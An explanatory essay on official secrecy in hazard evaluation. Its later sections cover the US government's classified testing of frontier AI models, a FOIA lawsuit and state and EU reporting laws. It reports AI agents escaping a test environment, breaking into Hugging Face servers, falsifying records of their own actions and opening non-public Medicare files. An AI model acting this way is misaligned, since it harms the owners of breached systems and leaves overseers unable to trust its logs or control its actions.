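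The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that others could misuse, read both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The scientists argued that other laboratories needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in birds and test vaccines against it. Flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of work in January 2012.

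The board changed its advice in March, after seeing revised manuscripts and more information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Part of the problem was that nobody had a workable system for sending the details to every laboratory that needed them while keeping them from everyone else, so the option Swire calls information sharing was not available in practice.

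There is no public evidence that anyone has used the papers for an attack in the fourteen years since. That is reassuring, but fourteen years is too short to rule out a small risk. Even if the chance of an attack were one in five each year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of none in that time. A risk far too small to detect this way would still matter, because an attack could kill millions.

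The delay helped by giving the board time to reconsider, though it set the scientists back a few months. Nobody could have withdrawn the mutations once they were published, which is a good reason to be more careful about publishing a method than a warning. A warning about a flood wall doesn't cause a flood, and every month of delay leaves people at risk of one.

### Do people speak more frankly in secret?

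The nuclear industry's best argument for confidentiality is that reviewers can criticise a plant more bluntly if their report won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The industry's safety body, INPO, sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to examine each plant about every two years. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant. INPO shares the grade with the company's executives, who dislike getting a poor one in front of their peers. The court in *Critical Mass* accepted that it was important for the NRC to keep receiving such voluntary reports, and didn't require the agency to prove that publication would stop them.

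American reactors became more reliable after INPO began work, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. But after the Three Mile Island accident the NRC also tightened its rules, operators improved their training, and owners learned that shutdowns were expensive. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. Even if INPO's reviews caused much of the improvement, that doesn't show that keeping them secret helped. Peer pressure, expert advice and repeat visits might have worked nearly as well if INPO had published a summary of its reviews.

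The reviews have also missed serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving a cavity about the size of a football. INPO's confidential reviews and the NRC's public inspections had both missed the corrosion for years. Secrecy also has its own drawback. GAO found that INPO's private warnings to the industry sometimes took the place of the NRC's public notices.

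Aviation has better evidence that protection encourages reporting. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. The crew reported it through United's new internal programme for confidential safety reports, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

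The FAA then set up a national reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Reports grew from a few hundred a month to roughly 100,000 a year before the pandemic. NASA puts a selection of the anonymised reports in a public database, where anyone can read about the hazards without learning which pilots made the mistakes.

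More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The number of reports may rise because there is more danger, because people trust the system more, or because the form is easier to fill in. NASA warns against using voluntary reports to estimate how often something happens. Reports also have to be analysed to prevent many accidents. Airlines run similar protected programmes with the FAA, and in 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not making full use of those reports to identify national safety trends.

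The US industry and the FAA say the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Shared safety data probably contributed, but airlines also installed better equipment to warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft. A better test of protected reporting would be to compare airlines that introduced it in different years and check whether their rates of dangerous incidents fell afterwards.

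The argument that confidentiality encourages frank reporting is a good reason to protect the people who report, and sometimes their raw accounts. It is a much weaker reason to hide the conclusions a regulator draws from those accounts. It is weaker still when the law requires the information, because a company that must file a flood study can't lawfully refuse. The company might write a vaguer study, but a regulator can reject one that is too vague to use.

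### Do warnings cause alarm?

Officials have some reason to worry that disclosure will alarm the public. In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines, relying on unpublished research, warned doctors and the press that certain newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The absolute risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 to about 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers have linked the scare to about 13,000 more abortions in England and Wales the next year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills do, so the warning probably harmed some of the women it was meant to protect.

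That was largely a failure of presentation. "Twice the risk" sounds frightening without the original risk for comparison, and women needed to know not to stop in the middle of a packet. Taking a few more days to write a better warning would have been easy to defend, but keeping the finding secret would have denied women and their doctors a choice they were entitled to make.

Contradictory information can cause as much alarm as early disclosure. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, a group of a few thousand at most. An NRC survey estimated that about 144,000 people within fifteen miles left. Officials had been giving conflicting accounts for two days, so many residents reasonably decided for themselves whether to leave.

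The evidence is more encouraging when a notice is specific and people can act on it. In a 2007 study of households in Bangladesh whose wells had been tested for arsenic, Malgosia Madajewicz and colleagues found that learning a well was unsafe made a household 37 percentage points more likely to switch to another well within a year. Households switched even though fetching water then took them about fifteen times as long.

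Publicity may also change what the owner of a hazard does. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts water suppliers between 1990 and 2003, during which a new law required the larger ones to post water-quality reports to their customers. They estimated that this cut those suppliers' total violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that *r* can be large, although fixing a water supply is usually quicker than protecting a reactor from a dam failure.

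The argument that a finding is unfinished also justifies secrecy only while analysts are checking the figures, and even then the agency can label the result preliminary. Once the agency considers the finding firm enough to demand action from a company, as the NRC did with Duke, it can hardly argue that the finding is too unreliable to share with the people at risk.

### Who judges the decision?

Even with better evidence, officials would still be estimating the harm from publishing records that may embarrass them. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, argued in 1999 that the conflict lies within democracy, because citizens need information to hold officials to account but may also want policies that cannot work in public. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* sets out his two grounds for accepting a secret: secrecy may be necessary, or there may be "second order publicity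 about first order secrecy". On the second ground, the contents can stay secret if the public can judge the decision to withhold them.

Necessity alone is a weak justification for secrecy. According to the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2026), the argument from necessity needs a threshold at which the threat becomes serious enough to outweigh the public's right to hold officials to account. For a hazard evaluation, the agency that wrote it usually decides whether the threat has reached that threshold.

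Thompson's other ground leads to a more practical test. He and Amy Gutmann had proposed in 1996 that a government may keep the details of a policy secret, but must disclose the policy itself and the fact that the details are secret. Citizens can't approve each secret as it arises, because asking them would reveal it, but they can accept or reject the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

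Pozen develops this into a distinction between deep and shallow secrets, terms he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if the public knows that officials are withholding something, and deep if a small, like-minded group hides even the fact that there is a secret. Most secrets fall somewhere between, depending on how many and what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they find out. People can agree in advance to shallow secrets of a certain kind, but Pozen doubts that they can meaningfully agree to deep ones, because they can't foresee what they are agreeing to and may never get a chance to review it.

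The Oconee records included both deep and shallow secrets. George Wilson's memo on dam failures, which colleagues kept out of the official records, was close to a deep secret. The letters that Paul Koberstein requested became shallow secrets once the NRC sent him its list of redacted records, because he then knew there was something to appeal.

Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, objects that Gutmann and Thompson's test relies on the officials it is meant to restrain. Giving reasons for a secret can itself reveal something, and only the government can calculate how much, so the government can refuse to give reasons or give very general ones. His example is the American intelligence budget. William Colby, a former CIA director, told Congress that publishing even the total would start a debate that soon exposed the agencies' activities.

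That prediction has not come true. Sagar's article appeared in 2007, the year Congress required the government to disclose the total national intelligence budget. The government has published the total every year since and still keeps most of the details secret. This supports Sagar's suspicion of officials' estimates of harm, but it also shows that a legislature can compel the government to disclose a secret's existence and size while the rest stays secret.

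His objection is also weaker for hazard evaluations than for spying. An intelligence operation may fail if anyone suspects it exists, but everyone knows that reactors stand near dams and that regulators study them. An agency would reveal very little by announcing that it was withholding part of a named plant's flood study. The more serious problem is vague reasons, such as the NRC's general claim that the Oconee details might help terrorists.

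Sagar considers giving the job to judges or legislators who can see the secret, but worries that the executive controls what reaches them. He concludes that democracies depend on leaks, and therefore on the character of leakers. The Oconee case strongly supports his conclusion, since the NRC's security claims got little serious scrutiny until two of its own engineers challenged them.

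## What does the US government withhold about its tests of frontier AI models?

The US government withholds the tests it uses on frontier AI models (the most advanced ones), the threshold at which a model qualifies for special review, the rules of that review, and the names of the organisations that get early access. It also has no duty to publish the results. A presidential order classifies only the tests and the threshold. Officials gave legal grounds for withholding the rest only after Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and some of those grounds look weak for a document that several companies had already seen.

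### What the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary review (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The order requires three agencies to develop it and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They are the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

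The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It then says that the NSA's director will make "such a determination", but it is unclear which determination this means. In his *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took this to mean the decision on when to share assessments (Budd, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists reads it differently in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which says that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If so, outsiders can't check the standard or the director's decisions.

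The review is a "voluntary framework." Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help it choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The partners are supposed to use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", not before its public release, as news reports often said. The public may therefore have to wait longer, while the government and then a group of chosen organisations use a model that nobody else can examine. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, among others. These could stop the government from publishing even a one-line verdict, depending on how officials write them.

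Section 3 states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against the developer Anthropic, which had to suspend worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Seeing this happen to a competitor gives other developers a strong reason to volunteer for review, so the terms of the voluntary review matter almost as much as binding rules would.

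The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The public can't judge whether any of this has happened without knowing the criteria and who takes part.

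### The halt to CAISI's reports

Before the order, most of the government's published work on AI models came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so what the public learned about American models depended on what officials and companies chose to disclose.

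The government then became less open. It deleted a May announcement of testing agreements, and on 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI because of national security concerns. According to Budd, the reports said officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models.

Budd wrote on 26 June to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal American technology. But he asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and AI companies. He also valued CAISI's public reports on Chinese models, in which it had warned American businesses about security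 weaknesses in models from the developer DeepSeek.

CAISI later published assessments of two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the reported halt was either temporary or partial. The most likely explanation is that officials treat Chinese and American models differently. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so CAISI can test them without promising the developer confidentiality. A report on a Chinese model's weaknesses also helps American companies compete, as Budd's letter shows.

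If that is the policy, the public will learn most about the models least relevant to the new review. A business choosing between a Chinese model and an American one would know the government's assessment of only the Chinese model, even if the American model was much better at breaking into computers.

### The framework nobody published

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry were under way, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official seemed to accept this, but said that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

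The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the document, and that only companies in the process would see the details. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), other developers, researchers and American allies would have to guess at the details.

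Some details are known because people briefed on the meetings talked to reporters. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises them. The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk, but doesn't clearly define either part of that description. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use.

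Open-source models are reportedly exempt. This gap is important because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. There may be a good reason for the exemption, such as the difficulty of restricting models whose code is already public. But an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing about the exemption, and Congress and the public can't object to it unless they know it exists.

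CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government doesn't have to publish the results of its reviews, and that neither it nor the companies have to reveal whether a given company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but his comment shows only that the developer was satisfied. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, publishes some of its results.

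### Protect Democracy's requests

Protect Democracy sent its requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the order to Anthropic. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had announced on 14 July. GOLD EAGLE collects reports of software flaws, including those AI models find, and coordinates repairs.

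The group's lawyer gave the court the wording of the requests (El-Mallawany, 2026, in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). Three of the six items covered the framework's text, participants and legal authority, and the other three covered much the same information about GOLD EAGLE.

The agencies made little progress on the request. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office said it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into an email. By 1 September, neither Commerce nor the Treasury had acknowledged the request.

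Protect Democracy sued that day in the federal district court in Washington. In its *Complaint* (Protect Democracy, 2026), the group expressly excluded classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds, from its request. It asked only for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", including the criteria for granting or refusing access to models. This was sensible, because the request would have been harder to defend if it had included the test questions.

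The group also asked for an early court order, called a preliminary injunction, requiring the agencies to produce the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. It conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases. But judges have granted them when records would lose their value after a certain date, as with records about the census and an impeachment trial. The group argued that, in this case, a law that GOLD EAGLE depended on was due to expire on 30 September and new models were passing through the secret review every few weeks.

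It also argued for urgency by citing a recent accident. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts. Protect Democracy complained that the people working on this problem couldn't tell whether the government's review tested for it. The government could answer that question without disclosing any of its tests.

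### The September agreement and the October refusal

The two sides soon reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy cut its request from six items to four: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that officials had given AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its broad request for lists of the companies that had joined or been considered.

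On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, not even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small AI news blog, describes the accompanying Vaughn index:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
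| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. That wording may exaggerate how much the refusal broke a promise, since agreeing which records to look for doesn't oblige an agency to release them. But the agreement did get Protect Democracy an index within two months, much sooner than many FOIA requesters get one.

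Outsiders can learn something new from the index even without the records. The framework is only seven pages long, so the leaked summary may cover a good part of it. The first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework was complete. Officials were therefore deciding who could use powerful models before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. That fits the events of June, when Commerce at first restored Mythos 5 only to chosen organisations and OpenAI limited new models to partners at the government's request.

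The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Either the search missed them or officials gave companies no written terms, which would be odd for a programme that was already receiving reports of flaws. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to order a better search.

### Do the exemptions fit?

Exemption 1, for classified information, is the government's strongest claim and the most surprising, because in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Protect Democracy had relied on that remark. In October ONCD wrote that releasing the withheld information could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

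Both could be true. Officials may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which the rules allow if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. The August remark may also have been careless. Or the framework may contain a few classified details, such as a description of the threshold, in which case the agencies should be able to remove them and release the rest. At least part of a seven-page guide for companies could very likely be released without endangering the country.

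ONCD's phrase "grave damage" doesn't settle the matter, because it is not the test for any classification level. Under the executive order on classification, the test is "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret and "serious damage" for Secret. If the framework was already classified when officials reviewed it with companies on 4 August, everyone who saw it should have had a security clearance. A judge could reasonably ask who classified it, when, and who had read it by then.

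Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and the government relies here on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That Act exempts from FOIA the cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government under it. Threat indicators include information about software flaws and signs that someone is attacking a network. The claim would fit many of the reports that GOLD EAGLE receives, but it looks much weaker for rules that officials wrote themselves or for a list of organisations allowed to use a model.

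Exemption 5 covers internal advice, and the government invokes three privileges under it: for deliberation, for communications with lawyers and for presidential communications. The first two fit the draft executive order well, since it was unfinished and contained an exchange with the Justice Department's lawyers, but they fit the framework poorly. The White House said the framework was complete, and an agency normally can't claim that a policy is still internal advice after adopting it and showing it to outsiders. The government could reply that the version of 31 July was still a draft, and Forlini reported some uncertainty about whether it was final.

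The presidential privilege is a better argument because it can also cover final documents. But it protects communications among the president and his close advisers. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply it to a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the government. The document at issue here went beyond the government, to Meta and Nvidia.

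The government's best claim is probably Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. The government says the lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Companies usually keep their customers' names private, and under the Boeing 737 MAX ruling this protection can extend to officials' own messages. But the government chose or approved these partners, so the lists also record official decisions. The agencies might protect the customers by releasing the messages without names, which would at least show how many organisations got access and on what conditions.

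The draft order is the only record the government cites for the legal authority behind the two programmes. The published order refers only to the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". If the draft is the only relevant record, the public cannot learn which statute, if any, the government thinks supports the review. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions by 6 November.

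### The case for keeping the tests private

The government has said little in public about its reasons for withholding information. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the government holds that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. CBS News got no answer to repeated requests for comment in September.

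The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, though. A developer that knew them could train its model to do well, or to score just below the threshold and avoid the review. Tests of hacking ability may also use real software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so publishing them would help attackers.

Early access also lets agencies probe a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public gets it, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a new model found a way into the software that runs a water system, a month's head start could let the government and its trusted partners repair the flaw before criminals could use the same model to find it. They would lose that advantage if they announced the discovery on the first day.

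Secrecy is harder to judge when the government wants to exploit a flaw. The NSA might prefer to keep a flaw for spying on a foreign government, which only works while the flaw stays secret, but every hospital or bank using the same software also stays exposed. Because the agency benefits from leaving the danger in place, this secrecy needs more outside scrutiny than secrecy about a flaw the government is helping to repair.

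There is also a security argument for withholding the partners' names, since a thief might find it easier to steal an unreleased model from a regional utility than from the developer. But Protect Democracy worries that officials could give access to favoured companies, and outsiders can't rule that out without the names. Publishing the selection criteria now and the names after the model's general release would address much of both concerns.

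These arguments mostly support temporary secrecy. Information about a flaw or a model no longer needs the same protection once the flaw is repaired or the model is released. Officials can also publish a test they have retired if it doesn't reveal the ones still in use.

### Secret tests and secret rules

Critics of the framework mostly accept that some of the testing must be confidential. On 9 September, 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent Trump ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The groups, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold "some portions", but said the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational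 details.

This request is broader than the lawsuit. A "standard" could include the classified threshold for a covered model, which Protect Democracy left out. The groups would have a stronger case for a plain description of the threshold, such as the kinds of attack that count, than for the exact score.

The distinction between tests and rules is convincing. A driving examiner doesn't publish the route, but anyone can read what a driver must be able to do and how to appeal. Knowing that the government gets a model for 30 days, or which officials decide whether it is covered, wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote more bluntly on X that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

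Some details are borderline. A thief could learn from the reported rules for storing a model under review what defences to expect, so officials might reasonably redact the technical specifications. That would justify removing only a paragraph or two, but the agencies withheld everything.

As ARI and its allies argued, a framework that only the largest companies have read also puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Small developers can't prepare for a review whose terms they don't know, and the large companies that reviewed the draft had a chance to shape it.

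El-Mallawany reports that Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, argued in August for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor thought the value of trusted, independent standards outweighed any risk from disclosing them. He went further than the coalition did. His proposal would be unwise for tests built on unrepaired flaws, but it is a better idea for routine tests, where there is little danger and a large benefit in letting many laboratories check one another's results.

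### What Congress has asked for

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want more than publication. In a letter, they urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 14 October 2026). They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for models' ability to escape a closed test environment, the failure behind the Hugging Face attack.

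Mandatory standards would probably be harder to keep secret, because agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it can bind anyone. There are exceptions, such as the confidential security directives that the Transportation Security Administration sends to airlines. But an agency would have to justify an exception in law, whereas the White House could simply decide not to publish a voluntary framework.

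## What must AI developers report, and how much of it becomes public?

Large AI developers must report serious incidents and some of their risk assessments to the authorities in the European Union and California. New York and Illinois will require similar reports from 1 January 2027. The public gets developers' safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, but the three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, with no time limit and no public-interest override. Britain has no law requiring such reports, and neither does the United States at the federal level, where the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

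| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | No statute |
| **What officials receive** | Full report on each model; serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Access to models, by agreement |
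| **Who receives it** | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | UK AISI |
| **Deadline** | Model report by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Incidents in 15 days; summaries every three months | Incidents in 72 hours; summaries every three months | As in New York; audit report 30 days after the developer gets it | None |
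| **What developers must publish** | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework; a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report and a summary | Nothing; UK AISI publishes some results |
| **What developers may redact** | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | As in California | As in California | Depends on the agreement |
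| **Can a records request reach the rest?** | Possibly, subject to exceptions | Not incident reports or internal-use summaries | Not incident reports, and probably not the summaries | Not incident reports, internal-use summaries or audit papers | Possibly, subject to exemptions |

The EU column describes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act.

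### The state laws

California's SB 53 came first. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with less revenue than that could therefore train a very powerful model and publish only basic facts about it, such as its languages and intended uses, but it would still have to report critical incidents.

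A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law requires only summaries, so a developer could probably comply without publishing the individual scores that another laboratory would need to check its conclusions.

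The developer also makes its own redactions. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original text for five years. The description is a little like a Vaughn index, but no judge uses it to review the redactions. The developer doesn't have to send the original to the state, and readers can't appeal a redaction. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a developer from redacting a bad result and summarising the rest as reassuring.

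Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. The public doesn't get these summaries, which are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. This is a serious gap, because outsiders know least about unreleased models and the public transparency report isn't due until release. There is a reasonable case for withholding details of an unreleased model, but the exemption continues after the model is released.

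New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds and most of its wording, but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of California's 15 days. It also lets the new state office write further rules, which could require developers to publish information after a critical incident. If the office uses that power, New York could make more information public than the other two states.

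The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421 from the state's public-records law, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. A court would probably read the Act as the legislature evidently meant it, and the state could still try the public-records law's ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

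All three states will also send their legislatures and governors yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about incidents. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's from January 2029. The reports may be quite vague, because so few companies train models of this size that officials will have trouble describing an incident usefully without revealing whose it was.

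### The Illinois audits

Illinois adds an outside check through SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's requirements, including the requirement to follow the developer's own framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* slightly overstates this in describing the law as the first in any state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose framework sets its danger thresholds too high.

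From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may read everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. No other outsider in any of the three states has a right to see the redacted text. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

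The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy, and officials who ask for access to the report receive a redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, but it gives officials no routine way to obtain one. The attorney general might get one during a lawsuit.

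The Illinois arrangement is weaker than most of the secrecy described so far because a company can withhold part of a safety audit from the regulator as well as the public. The NRC withheld its Oconee letters from the public, but its own staff could read them. A better rule would require companies to send the full report to the state and let the state defend the redactions, since the Act already protects the full report from disclosure.

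Developers that break the rules in New York or Illinois face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for those penalties, and both laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford such a fine, so it may worry more about the publicity.

### Which incidents count

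The short deadlines apply to very few events. The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. The term covers theft or loss of control of a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or enormous damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

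Whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported depends on those conditions. Nobody reported any injuries. But METR, one of the outside evaluators that investigated, found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, not trying to provoke deception. There is a good argument that this was a critical safety incident under California law, though OpenAI could answer that the falsification was too small to show a greater risk of catastrophe. The public has no right to read any report OpenAI may have filed with the state.

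In another case, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out.

On those facts, the delay probably didn't break any of the American deadlines, because opening files without hurting anyone is not a critical safety incident. The deadlines are still a useful comparison, since New York will give developers three days and all three states let them file a short report first and amend it later. OpenAI may have needed time to find out what the agent had opened, but it could have told Australia that it was still checking. Until a government knows that its files have been opened, it can't close the security gap or, if the files contain personal records, warn the people in them.

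Even if an incident met the definition, the developer would report it to state officials, and none of the three laws requires it to tell the company or foreign government whose systems its model entered. The laws do require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most stolen or exposed data wouldn't meet that threshold. For an intrusion, requiring developers to notify the victim would be more useful than requiring a faster report to officials in California or New York, and it would reveal almost nothing to attackers.

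### The European Union

The EU's regulator sees much more than its American counterparts. Under the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models give the AI Office a report by the time they release a model, unredacted except where national security law requires. They may sometimes send a provisional version and take up to 15 more working days to finish. The report explains why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable and describes the tests and safeguards. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored.

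The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category covers cyberattacks, so it fits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in better than any of the American definitions do.

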